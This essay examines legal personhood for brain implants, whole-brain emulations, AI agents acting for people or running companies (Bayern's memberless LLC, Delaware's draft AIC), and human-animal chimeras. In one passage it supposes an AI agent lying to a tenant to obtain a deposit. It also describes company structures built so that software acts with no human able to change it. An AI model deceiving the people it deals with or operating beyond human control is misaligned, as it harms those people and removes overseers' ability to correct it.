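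In 1983 the British health department issued a notice stating that an implant belongs to the patient, even after removal, and becomes part of the patient's estate after death. Quigley and Ayihongbe doubt that this has any firm legal basis. They cite *R v Bentham*, in which a man had pushed his fingers against the inside of his jacket to suggest a gun. The House of Lords held that he did not possess an imitation firearm, because "one cannot possess something which is not separate and distinct from oneself". If an implant has become part of the patient, the same reasoning suggests that the patient cannot own it.

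The classification affects both punishment and compensation. Under the sentencing guidelines they describe, the maximum for significant criminal damage was 12 weeks in custody, whereas an assault causing actual bodily harm could bring 51 weeks even in its second-lowest category. For damaged goods, a court awards the cost of repair or replacement plus some resulting losses. For an injury, it can also award money for pain and for the loss of an ability, up to about £322,000 for the worst brain injuries. Other scholars they cite argue that existing law could treat damage to an attached prosthesis as an offence against the person. That seems right for a speech implant, because someone who deliberately broke the Michigan woman's device would take away her voice, and the harm to her would not be limited to the price of a new device.

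Even if the implant counts as part of the user's body, someone else still controls its software and data. Quigley and Ayihongbe describe an American heart patient whose implanted defibrillator sends its readings to the manufacturer, Medtronic. Medtronic passed the readings to his doctor but refused to give them directly to him.

### Removal against the user's wishes

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 Australians who had tested an implant that learned their brain patterns and warned them of epileptic seizures. Four felt more in control of their lives. One woman, Patient 6, said the device "became me". Another, Patient 3, had never thought of herself as epileptic, and the constant warnings left her depressed and feeling she had no control. Six interviews are too few to show how common either reaction is, but they show that the same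 device can strengthen one person's sense of self and damage another's.

Trial participants usually agree in advance that surgeons will remove the device when the trial ends. Zhao and Lin discuss a woman known as Patient R, who did not want to give up her seizure-prediction implant and described losing it as losing "a part of me". They accept that her original consent may have been valid, but argue that consent to a later removal should not be final because nobody can know beforehand what living with such a device will be like. They recommend asking participants again once they have lived with the implant, and letting people leave a study without having to give up the device.

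Brain implants are usually removed for medical reasons. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil et al., 2025) reviewed 100 publications and found that 83% cited complications such as infection, while only seven discussed identity. Doctors remove infected implants to protect patients, but some writers call this "forced explantation" because patients may feel unable to refuse. Removal can itself be dangerous, and a few people with Parkinson's disease nearly died after losing their stimulators. The evidence of psychological harm is weaker because most studies reporting it did not assess patients properly before surgery.

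Some ethicists say that removing an implant can violate a right to "psychological continuity" or "mental integrity". These are examples of neurorights, proposed or existing rights that protect the brain and mind from misuse of technology. According to *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, a right to mental integrity already appears in the American Convention on Human Rights and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It is not obvious what such a right would require here, since the intrusion was the device for Patient 3 but its removal for Patient R. A right to continuity has to specify which version of the patient it protects, and the version who exists now has the better claim because she will undergo the surgery.

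Chile has gone furthest in writing protection for brain activity into its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and specially protects brain activity and the information it yields. In 2023 the Supreme Court relied on the amendment when it ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete brain data that one of its headsets had recorded from a former senator. That headset was removable. The amendment protects a person's brain activity but does not specify whether an implant that helps produce that activity is part of the person.

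A user's legal personhood also does not oblige anyone to keep the implant running. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes how insurers can refuse to cover maintenance of an experimental implant after a trial, and how manufacturers can stop making compatible parts or go out of business. A patient may then still have the implant but lose its benefits.

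## How would the law classify a whole-brain emulation?

A whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical computer simulation of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Nobody has made one of a human being, and it would have no living brain. A species test would exclude it because software is not an organism. Some of the state exclusion lists would clearly bar it from personhood, and others might not. None of them was written with the copied person's house, marriage and debts in mind.

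### Scan, model and run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a technical roadmap that researchers still use as a starting point. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model of how that brain works, and run the model on a computer.

Current methods of scanning a brain for emulation destroy it. As Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, technicians chemically preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The map does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs, so researchers also need to record the brain's activity while the animal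 is alive.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, whereas the parts of an emulation must also interact as the parts of the brain do. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. A court would have to consider this difference because both programs might claim to be the diarist.

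### From flies to humans

Biologists published the first connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, in 1986. It covered a worm with about 300 neurons. In September 2026 an international team published one for the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which has 166,700 neurons. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images, and the map contains 124 million connections.

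Researchers have used such maps to build worm models that reproduce basic behaviours and fly-brain models that correctly predict which circuits control feeding and grooming. At a neuroscience conference in late 2026, a team linked the fly's wiring to a digital body with 96 leg muscles. When they prompted the digital fly to turn, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity like that of a living fly, according to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*.

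In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems made a much bolder claim, that a simple model based on the fly connectome had controlled a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). Two days later, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company described the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the model could control a body when it seemed to lack the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Carboncopies, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, called for agreed standards of success. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined later demonstrations in which virtual flies played video games and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of the demonstrations whose code he could find, the fly did not really turn what it sensed into movement.

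*The digital sphinx* (2026), by John Tuthill and colleagues, attached a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, even though worms have no legs. So if a program talked exactly like a dead man, a judge would have only weak evidence that it was a faithful copy of his brain.

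No one is close to emulating a human brain. In mice, the largest volume researchers have reconstructed in such detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. They have imaged a similar piece of human brain but have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. Recent fish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, and at that price a human connectome would cost more than $8 trillion. The price has fallen steeply, partly because AI now does much of the tracing, and the summary projects about $1 per neuron by 2030. It forecasts that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade.

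Even with cheaper maps, researchers would still have to record a living human brain neuron by neuron, which may be physically impossible. A researcher at MIT's McGovern Institute argues that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. Nobody yet knows which other details matter. The Allen Institute, which contributed to the 2025 report, says emulating a human brain is "likely a few decades away".

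### Which exclusions would apply?

An emulation would fail the species test that the Tennessee Senate removed, because it is neither biologically alive nor an organism. It does come from a human being, but through scanning rather than reproduction. Excluding emulations harms nobody if only living matter can be conscious, but otherwise a species test would deny personhood to something that thinks and suffers as the original person did.

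Companies are legal persons even though they fail a species test, so failing one does not rule out some other legal status for an emulation. An exclusion list can rule it out. Tennessee's enacted list includes software, and an emulation is software. The emulation's lawyer could argue that it is a person who runs on software, as other people run on neurons, but a judge would have little room to agree because the statute names software.

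A ban on "artificial intelligence" is harder to apply. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah do not define the term. An emulation would be artificial because people made it, and intelligent if it worked. But nobody would have designed it to imitate intelligence. It would be able to do arithmetic because the person it was copied from learned it as a child, and its makers might not understand how it did the sums. The second argument reasonably reflects what the term usually means, but I expect most judges would class a talking computer program as AI.

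Ohio's bill would clearly cover an emulation, because its broad definition of AI fits one exactly. Missouri's bill takes its definition from federal law, where the main definition covers machine-based systems that work towards "human-defined objectives". An emulation would have its own objectives, so that definition might not cover it.

If a court decided that an emulation was not AI, the emulation could still count as an "inanimate object" under Idaho and Utah law, though the term fits a running program awkwardly. Utah's catch-all item would not apply, because an emulation does not belong to a taxonomic domain.

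### The emulation and the estate

Daniel is married and terminally ill. He owns a house, owes a bank $50,000 and has lent his brother $20,000. His will leaves everything to his wife, Ruth. A company slices and scans his brain, and a year later an emulation with his memories starts running. It asks for the house, insists that it is still married to Ruth and wants the brother to repay the loan.

The first question is whether Daniel has died. Brain death requires an irreversible loss of function, and the emulation's lawyer might argue that Daniel's brain functions are not lost, because they are running again on a computer. But the test concerns the functions of a bodily organ, and Daniel's brain has been cut into thousands of slices. Cryonics offers a comparison. Mullock and Romanis, in *Cryopreservation and current legal problems*, describe it as freezing the body after death in the hope of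 reanimation. The law treats the customer as dead despite that hope.

Courts sometimes restore property to people wrongly declared dead, such as a missing sailor who comes home. These people recover their property because they never died, which the emulation cannot show.

The company also has to choose when to scan Daniel's brain. Slicing it while he is alive would kill him, and a victim's consent is generally no defence to homicide. American assisted-dying laws let some patients take a lethal drug themselves but do not let a technician kill them. The company would therefore have to wait until a doctor declared him dead, but brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes of death.

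Once Daniel is legally dead, existing rules dispose of the emulation's claims:

- **The house.** Daniel's executor pays the bank from the estate, and Ruth inherits what is left. The emulation cannot inherit unless it is a legal person. Daniel could have left money in trust to pay for its servers, since many states allow trusts for an animal or a stated purpose, often for a limited period. A human trustee would control the money.
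- **The marriage.** It ended when Daniel died, so Ruth may marry again. If the law treated the emulation as Daniel, she would still be married to it, and a new wedding would make her a bigamist.
- **The loans.** The brother owes the $20,000 to the estate. The emulation does not owe the bank anything, even though it remembers signing for the loan.

The emulation might be part of Daniel's estate. If he owned the file, Ruth would inherit it with his other property. More probably, the company's standard terms would give the company control. Marinotti and Lubin make a similar point in the legal news service JURIST (2021), using a television series about uploaded minds. They warn that the imbalance of power behind take-it-or-leave-it contracts with technology companies could continue after the customer's death.

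The emulation could not be a party to new contracts. If it rented a storage unit, a court might hold that whoever ran it had made the agreement, as with an online shop that takes orders automatically. Nor could it be prosecuted for new crimes, so prosecutors would have to look for a human or a company that was responsible. Daniel could not be prosecuted for crimes he committed before the scan, since a criminal case ends when the defendant dies. If the law instead treated the emulation as Daniel, the emulation could stand trial for a fraud he had committed, which would at least prevent people from using a scan to escape punishment.

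### Is the emulation Daniel?

Whether the emulation is a person and whether it is Daniel are separate questions. A legislature could make it a new legal person, with rights of its own but without Daniel's house, marriage or debts. Theories of personal identity bear mainly on whether it is Daniel.

On a bodily theory such as animalism, Daniel died when his body did, and the emulation is someone or something else, however well it remembers his childhood. This view matches existing inheritance law and is compatible with giving the emulation rights of its own.

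According to a psychological theory that goes back to John Locke, a person continues as long as their memories, character and intentions do. The theory explains why most people think that if surgeons moved Daniel's brain into another body, Daniel would go with it. It implies that he survived the scan, so his will should never have taken effect. He would also still owe the bank and be guilty of the fraud.

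A problem for the psychological theory is that memories can be copied. Suppose the scan had been harmless and Daniel were still alive when the emulation demanded his house. Nobody would give it the house, even though it would have the same memories as in the original case. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection in the 1950s with an example in which two brothers both seem to remember the life of Guy Fawkes. The brothers are two different people, so they cannot both be Fawkes.

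Defenders of the theory can add a rule against branching, under which someone survives only if there is a single successor. On that version, Daniel survives as an emulation until a technician copies the program, and then he ceases to exist, even though copying did not change the program that was running. That is hard to accept, and it would be a very bad rule for inheritance. Derek Parfit argued instead that identity is not what matters in survival, and that memories and character can matter just as much when two successors have them. A legislature that agreed could stop asking which copy was Daniel and divide his rights, for example by protecting every copy from deletion but giving the house to only one.

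*Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2* (Brenner, 2024) considers several other views of what an uploaded person would be, including a soul, a computer, a pattern and no self at all. Their legal consequences differ. If the person were a particular computer, moving the program to a new server would replace one person with another. If the person were a pattern, two copies would be one person in two places, and each might be guilty of the other's crimes. If the person were a soul, a court could not test for it. The *AI and the Afterlife Report*, from the religious think tank Theos, argues that the idea of uploading a mind rests on questionable assumptions.

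### Copies, pauses and votes

The law has rarely needed a theory for counting people, because counting bodies has nearly always worked. A body is in one place at a time, and nobody can duplicate it or restore it from a backup. Identical twins share a genome but are two people. Courts usually treat a defendant with multiple personalities as one person. Birth certificates, passports and fingerprints all tie a record to one body.

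If the company starts two copies of Daniel's file on Monday, neither is the original, and by Friday they will have had different experiences. The law could recognise whichever copy Daniel had named in advance, as he named an heir. The other copy would have the same memories of Daniel's life and, if it were conscious, as much to lose.

Anders Sandberg, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, asks whether a contract would bind both copies of a party, what would happen to a marriage, and whether every copy would be guilty of crimes committed before the copying. Joint loans already offer a model for contracts. When two people sign a loan together, the lender can often demand the full amount from either, so both copies could owe what the original person owed before the split, and each could be solely responsible for its own later promises. Texas company law offers another model, letting a company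 divide in two and allocate its assets and debts between the successors. Some companies have used this procedure to isolate costly lawsuits, and an emulation could likewise leave its debts with a copy that it planned to delete. Guilt is harder to divide, because punishing both copies for one fraud doubles the punishment, while punishing only one lets an equally guilty copy go free.

Copying does the most damage to voting. If each copy has a vote, a candidate with enough servers can create voters, as Hoel fears with AI systems. A rule of one vote per scanned person would prevent this but would leave most copies without a vote, even after decades of separate life. A minimum age of 18 wouldn't help unless the law specified calendar years, because an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through 18 years in under a week. Citizenship is also a problem, because an emulation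 is not born and the U.S. Constitution grants citizenship to persons "born or naturalized" in the country.

Pausing does not fit the existing categories either. A paused emulation resembles a patient under anaesthetic more than a corpse, because someone can restart it. But if it stayed paused for fifty years, its property could not pass to heirs unless courts had something like the rules that let them declare a missing person dead. A ten-year prison sentence would mean little to an emulation that was paused throughout. Gizmodo, reporting on Sandberg's work, raises the question of whether an emulation would have a right to run in real time so that it could interact with the rest of society. It is also unclear whether a company that erases a running copy but keeps a backup from five minutes earlier has killed someone or caused five minutes of amnesia.

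### The case for refusing personhood

Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) divides the reasons for granting legal personality into instrumental ones, such as accountability and administrative efficiency, and inherent ones, such as moral worth and autonomy. He argues that neither kind yet justifies personhood for AI. The instrumental reasons are weak for emulations too, because a trust or a company can hold the money. The inherent reasons are stronger for an emulation than for a chatbot, because an emulation copies a being who certainly had moral worth, but they depend on whether the copy is faithful and conscious.

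In *The Right to be Uploaded*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Kamil Muzyka discusses a more traditional reason to refuse emulations personhood, which is that a person must have a body and descend biologically from human parents. He reports that this is lawyers' most common response to the idea, though he suspects it reflects human chauvinism. One option he considers is to use emulations without personhood for work in lethal environments that needs "the human factor". If emulations can suffer, refusing them personhood in this way would mean sending someone with a human's memories to die as a piece of equipment. Another option is to give emulations the status of human persons. *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (Muzyka, 2014) takes up the legal consequences of granting such rights.

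The most practical reason to refuse emulations legal personhood is that whoever runs an emulation could control what it wants. A company could edit an emulation's memories, run a thousand versions and keep the one that agreed to sign. The emulation's signature or vote would then reflect the company's wishes rather than its own. This is a strong argument against letting emulations vote or make binding contracts while companies have that power. If anything, it is also an argument for protecting them from editing and deletion.

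Sandberg expects emulations to gain legal personhood if they come to behave like humans. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals, whose moral status is uncertain. He told Live Science that people should assume emulated animals might be as conscious as real ones, and suggested giving them virtual painkillers or leaving pain out of the simulation. A legislature could apply the same caution to human emulations without making them legal persons, by forbidding people to hurt, edit or erase them, as it already forbids cruelty to dogs.

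## Who is the person when a human and an AI act as one agent?

A hybrid agent is a human and an AI system that decide and act together, so that neither alone produces the act. Their legal status is rarely in doubt, because the human is a legal person and no American state treats the AI as one. It is harder to decide whose act it was when the two together make a contract or injure somebody.

One kind of hybrid agent is a person whose AI agent trades, signs or speaks in their name. For example, Nina, a landlord, might let an AI agent answer her tenants, sign leases and sell shares when she needs cash. She sets limits at the start and reads a weekly summary.

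Another case is a team whose human members see only some of its decisions. At an insurer, five employees might set the rules for forty AI agents that approve or refuse claims, then check a sample of the results. Finance is moving this way. Spotlight Delaware (2026) quotes Patrick Callahan, who chairs a state committee on AI, as saying that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock-trading platforms.

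The AI can also run the whole business. At Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

### How the law assigns an act

The law mostly treats software as a tool, so what the software does counts as the act of whoever uses it. If Nina's AI agent signs a lease to rent out her apartment, Nina is the landlord. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms.

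Under agency law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal. The agent's acts bind the principal if they fall within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, does not count a computer program as an agent because an agent must be a person, so the term "AI agent" is misleading in law.

If Nina tells a human broker to buy 100 shares and the broker buys 10,000, she can sue the broker. If her software makes the same mistake, the loss falls on her or the seller, because the software has no money and owes her no duties. A court would probably leave the loss with Nina, since she chose the software and the seller could not see her instructions.

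Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

Knowledge is harder to assign than acts. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a case in which a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the seller must have known the price was a mistake. The court asked what the programmer had known when writing the program, found no such knowledge, and held that the exchange had broken its contract. This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it suits Nina's agent badly because the agent can do things that no programmer considered.

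A company can only act through others, so the law treats what its directors and employees do in their jobs as the company's own acts. An American appeals court went further in 1987 and let a jury add together what a bank's different employees knew. Combining the employees' knowledge would not help against the insurer if its AI agents refused every claim from one neighbourhood and none of the five employees noticed. A claim that required proof of knowledge would fail, but a negligence claim could succeed on the ground that the employees should have checked.

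A biological definition of personhood does not help with any of these disputes. A species test would establish that Nina is a person and her software is not, which nobody in the lawsuit denies. That rules out the software, but it does not settle whether Nina, her company or the developer is responsible.

### Is the AI part of the person's mind?

One way to decide whose act it was is to treat the AI as part of the human. "The Extended Mind" (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, compares two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto's belief about the address is partly in the notebook. In their view, a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking when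 it happens outside.

"The Extended Mind" does not count everything a person consults as part of the mind. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it with him, can use it easily and trusts it without checking. The paper also suggests that he must have consciously accepted the information earlier. Nina's agent might meet the first three conditions, but it fails the last whenever it writes something new, such as a reply to a tenant that she has never read and so never accepted.

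In 2016, Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos argued from the thesis that if a phone or laptop can be part of someone's mind, deliberately damaging it can be a personal assault as well as damage to property. On their view, someone who burned Otto's notebook would have destroyed part of his memory. This extends the argument about implants to devices outside the body. American courts have come close to the idea but have not relied on it. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court joked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for a part of human anatomy. It held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, but it based this on how much private information phones contain.

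The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who argue that a thing can constantly affect someone's thinking without being part of it. On this view, Otto's notebook is a tool he relies on heavily.

Using the thesis in law also raises practical problems. Otto owns his notebook, and it does nothing until he opens it. Nina's agent runs on a company's servers, acts while she sleeps and changes whenever the company updates it. The same model serves millions of other people, whose minds would all overlap with hers. The problem would be worse in criminal law. If the agent lied to a tenant to get a deposit, the lie would be Nina's own thought, and she might be guilty of a fraud she knew nothing about. Legislatures can protect people like Otto more simply, by setting a heavier penalty for destroying a device someone depends on.

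Even if the extended mind thesis is right, it does not undermine a species test, because the thesis is about where a mind is and the test classifies organisms. Otto's notebook may hold part of his memory, but it is not part of the organism being classified.

### A company with no members

The law could also put the AI inside a legal person that already exists. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a juridical person owned by "members", who are not usually liable for its debts. It runs under an operating agreement, a private contract that can say almost anything. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, saw what this might mean for software and proposed the zero-member LLC in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). His later essay, *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), sets out the method:

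1. A founder creates an ordinary LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers the software's hardware and intellectual property to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The company could then buy a house, sign contracts and sue, all as the software directed. The software would have no rights of its own, but in practice it would have most of the powers that private law gives a person. It would not need to be very intelligent. A program that brokers cloud storage could fill this role if it had some way of hiring a lawyer. Without a lawyer, the company would lose by default to anyone who sued it.

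Most of the dispute is about the last step. Bayern reports that the lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC, because statutes such as New York's define one as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern answers that definitions do not normally override a statute's working rules, and that New York's statute describes circumstances in which a memberless company survives. The uniform LLC act, a model for many states, gives a company 90 days without members before it has to dissolve. Bayern reads that period as a default that the operating agreement can change. Virginia lets people form an LLC without members and sets no deadline for finding one.

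Bayern is probably right that the statutes allow memberless companies. But as he acknowledges, the provisions he cites were largely written for companies that lawyers set up in advance and keep until a client needs one. A judge could accept a company that temporarily has no owner and still refuse one designed never to have an owner.

Bayern replies that a court would need a good reason to refuse. He imagines a robot-controlled company that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours find out that a robot controls the company. If the court dissolved it, would the seller get the house back and keep the money? The example shows that reversing old transactions would be unfair, but not that the company should continue, because a court could leave the sale alone and order the company to sell its assets and close.

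His alternatives are harder to attack because their companies do have members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and withdraw from both. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 votes to change anything, and pay 20 of them to promise always to vote no, so that no change could get more than 980 votes. Four friends who agreed not to interfere with the software would achieve much the same thing. Only one state would have to permit such a company, since other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was formed.

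Another critic, Lynn LoPucki, wrote that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. That is a reason to change the statutes, and Bayern agrees that legislatures can do so.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware is considering a type of company that an AI agent would openly manage. After a joint resolution by state legislators, a subcommittee began drafting rules for testing AI agents in corporate governance (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). The result is the draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced it as of 19 November, and Spotlight Delaware reports that legislators will probably take it up in 2027.

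The draft would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage the business, and a single member, usually another company, would provide the money. AICs could operate only in a supervised trial lasting 30 months, and the act would expire after 36 months. Each company would have to tell customers that it was a temporary test and that the state did not endorse it. It could do any lawful business except banking.

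The draft also defines "individual" biologically, as "a living human being", but its definition of "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. The agent would therefore be a person for the purpose of holding one job, without the rights of a natural person or of a company.

Delaware's design is close to the opposite of Bayern's. An AIC without a member dissolves, and one AIC cannot be the member of another, which rules out the pair of companies that own each other. If the agent stops working, the member has to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. The member can retrain the agent or close the company at any time. Delaware's Secretary of State and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework, wrote in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction.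 The draft, however, allows only the member to sue in the company's name.

The most original provisions presume that the company knows any fact its agent holds or "can derive" from its training and abilities, and that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen. These rules would solve the insurer's problem, because the company could not defend itself by showing that no employee had noticed the pattern. But they may go too far, because an agent built on a large language model can derive much of what is on the public internet, and an AIC might therefore be presumed to know about every published safety warning. The draft says "presumed", so the company can probably offer evidence to the contrary.

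Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business anyway, so it is better to give them a legal form that victims can sue than to drive them offshore. Critics have focused on the protection for owners. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker found the liability shield too generous. In October James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents from Delaware's governor and warned that federal legislation could follow. His inquiry may not last, because the Democrat Robert Garcia is the committee's incoming chair, according to *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026).

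### Do the state bans close this route?

Neither a species test nor an exclusion list stops an AI from acting through a company, as long as companies remain persons. In Bayern's structure the LLC owns the house, and the statutes still treat an LLC as a legal person. Tennessee's list excludes software, but the structure doesn't require the software to be a person. North Dakota's definition includes organisations and doesn't limit who or what may run one. The species test that Tennessee dropped would have made no difference, since an LLC's legal personhood doesn't depend on being human.

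Utah's ban is a little more threatening to such companies, because it forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. A court could decide that a company with no members, which does only what a program determines, is in effect an AI. But the state would have granted personhood to the company, as it does thousands of times a year, and a judge would need some way to distinguish this company from one whose human owners simply follow software's advice. Idaho's savings clause would probably protect an LLC but not a new form like the AIC.

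As Strohacker notes, Ohio's bill would ban AI from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, or in any "similar role". This would prevent Ohio from creating an AIC. It would probably cover Bayern's company too, since software that makes every decision has a role similar to a manager's. The bill's effect on a Delaware AIC doing business in Ohio is less clear, because Ohio courts would normally look to Delaware law on who manages a Delaware company.

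A company could easily get around the bar by appointing a human director who approves whatever the software suggests. A 2016 post on the Oxford Law Blogs warned that autonomous systems could be so useful that managers would become complacent and, in practice, leave them in charge. Even so, the bar would still have some value, because a human director owes the company duties and can be sued for neglecting them.

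A legislature that wanted to close the route would have to regulate companies, for example by requiring each one to have a human with real power over it. Delaware already requires corporate directors to be natural persons, but not LLC managers. An act described by Morrison Foerster also bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding nursing and physician licences in Delaware. A state can therefore reserve particular roles for humans without defining personhood.

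### A user, a shell company and a developer

Suppose Nina's AI agent cancels a boiler inspection, and the boiler leaks carbon monoxide. The gas badly injures her tenant Omar, whose lost earnings and medical costs total $600,000.

If Nina owns the building herself, the cancellation is her act, and she is probably liable because landlords have to keep their heating safe. Omar can recover from her insurance, her savings and her other buildings.

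Now suppose an LLC owns the building and uses the agent, and it has only $100,000 in assets and no insurance. Omar can sue the LLC, but he will probably recover at most $100,000. To reach Nina's own money, he would have to show that she herself was careless, perhaps by ignoring warnings about the boiler, or persuade a court to disregard the LLC's separate legal status.

Landlords have long divided one business into many companies with very little money in each. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, argues that AI makes this arrangement far more dangerous, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and examines when such a grant still leaves people with enough reason to take care. An AI-run company needs no staff and costs almost nothing to create, so an owner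 can divide a business this way at little expense. A rule that every company must hold a certain amount of capital then becomes ineffective.

Delaware's draft partly addresses this by requiring enough capital for the business and a separate application for each innovation. It is unclear how much Omar would gain. Under the draft, the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely for being the member. But the member must also keep the company's assets above its liabilities, and creditors can enforce that duty. Omar's claim is a liability, so on a literal reading Nina's holding company would have to put in enough to cover it, and the liability shield would protect very little. Jenkins (2026) notes that Ann Lipton, who writes for the Business Law Prof Blog, has questioned whether the AIC would give owners the intended protection. The drafters could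 resolve this by stating whether the duty to add capital continues after an accident.

Finally, suppose the agent cancelled the inspection because a defect in the model made it read "inspection overdue" as "inspection done". Omar could sue the developer, but he would have to prove that the defect existed and caused the leak. If the same model manages 5,000 buildings, it might make the same mistake in all of them in the same winter. Those losses would be hard to insure, because insurance normally relies on accidents happening at different times.

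Zucca concludes that the developer's incentives matter most, but under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. A developer would have enough reason to prevent such failures only if it bore nearly all of the losses that the companies using its model could not pay, or the full harm if nobody could observe its safety work. By comparison, banks that package loans and sell them to investors must keep at least 5% of the risk, though that rule has a different purpose. Capital rules like those for insurers would not be enough, because a firm that only has to survive 99.5% of years has little reason to prevent a shared failure that it expects less than once in 200 years. Zucca recommends adding together the liability of companies under common control, and making developers both liable for defects and able to pay.

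Ohio's strict rule for owners and users would help Omar. A company could not use its ordinary exemptions from liability to avoid responsibility for direct harm, and calling the model "aligned" would not by itself reduce the developer's liability for defects. But the bill, as Strohacker summarises it, does not require developers to hold any capital. If the boilers in hundreds of buildings failed at once, the tenants could all win their cases against a developer that had no money to pay them.

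## How much human material makes a chimera human?

Nina and her software are easy to tell apart because only Nina is an organism. An organism that is part human and part animal is harder to classify.

A chimera is an organism made of cells from two or more genetically distinct sources. Biology Pages' *Genetic Mosaics* describes a mouse with four parents, two with black fur and two with white. Its coat is patchy because each cell comes from one pair or the other. A hybrid, such as the mule offspring of a horse and a donkey, has the same mixed genome in every cell. A transgenic animal has one or a few genes from another species in an otherwise ordinary genome. Companies breed pigs with human genes so that patients are less likely to reject the pigs' organs.

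### People who are already mixed

Some people are chimeras, and most of them never find out. Karen Keegan learned that she was one after she needed a kidney and her family took tests to find a donor. The results suggested that she was not the biological mother of two of her three sons. *Disputed maternity leading to identification of tetragametic chimerism* (Yu, Kruskall and colleagues, 2002) traces this result to the fusion of two embryos, formed from two eggs and two sperm, that would normally have become non-identical twins. Keegan's blood contained only one of the two genomes, but other tissues contained both.

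Lydia Fairchild nearly lost her children because of the same condition. According to *The Case of Lydia Fairchild and Her Chimerism (2002)*, she applied for state assistance in Washington, and DNA tests matched her two children to their father but not to her. Prosecutors suspected welfare fraud. They ordered repeat tests, which gave the same result, and dismissed the father's statement that he had seen both births. Fairchild was pregnant again, so the judge sent a court officer to witness the delivery and the blood draws from mother and baby. That baby did not match her either, and the judge still thought she was deceiving the court. Her lawyer then found the report on Keegan. Technicians detected only one genome in Fairchild's hair, skin, cheek and blood, but a swab from her cervix contained a second, which matched the children. The judge dismissed the case.

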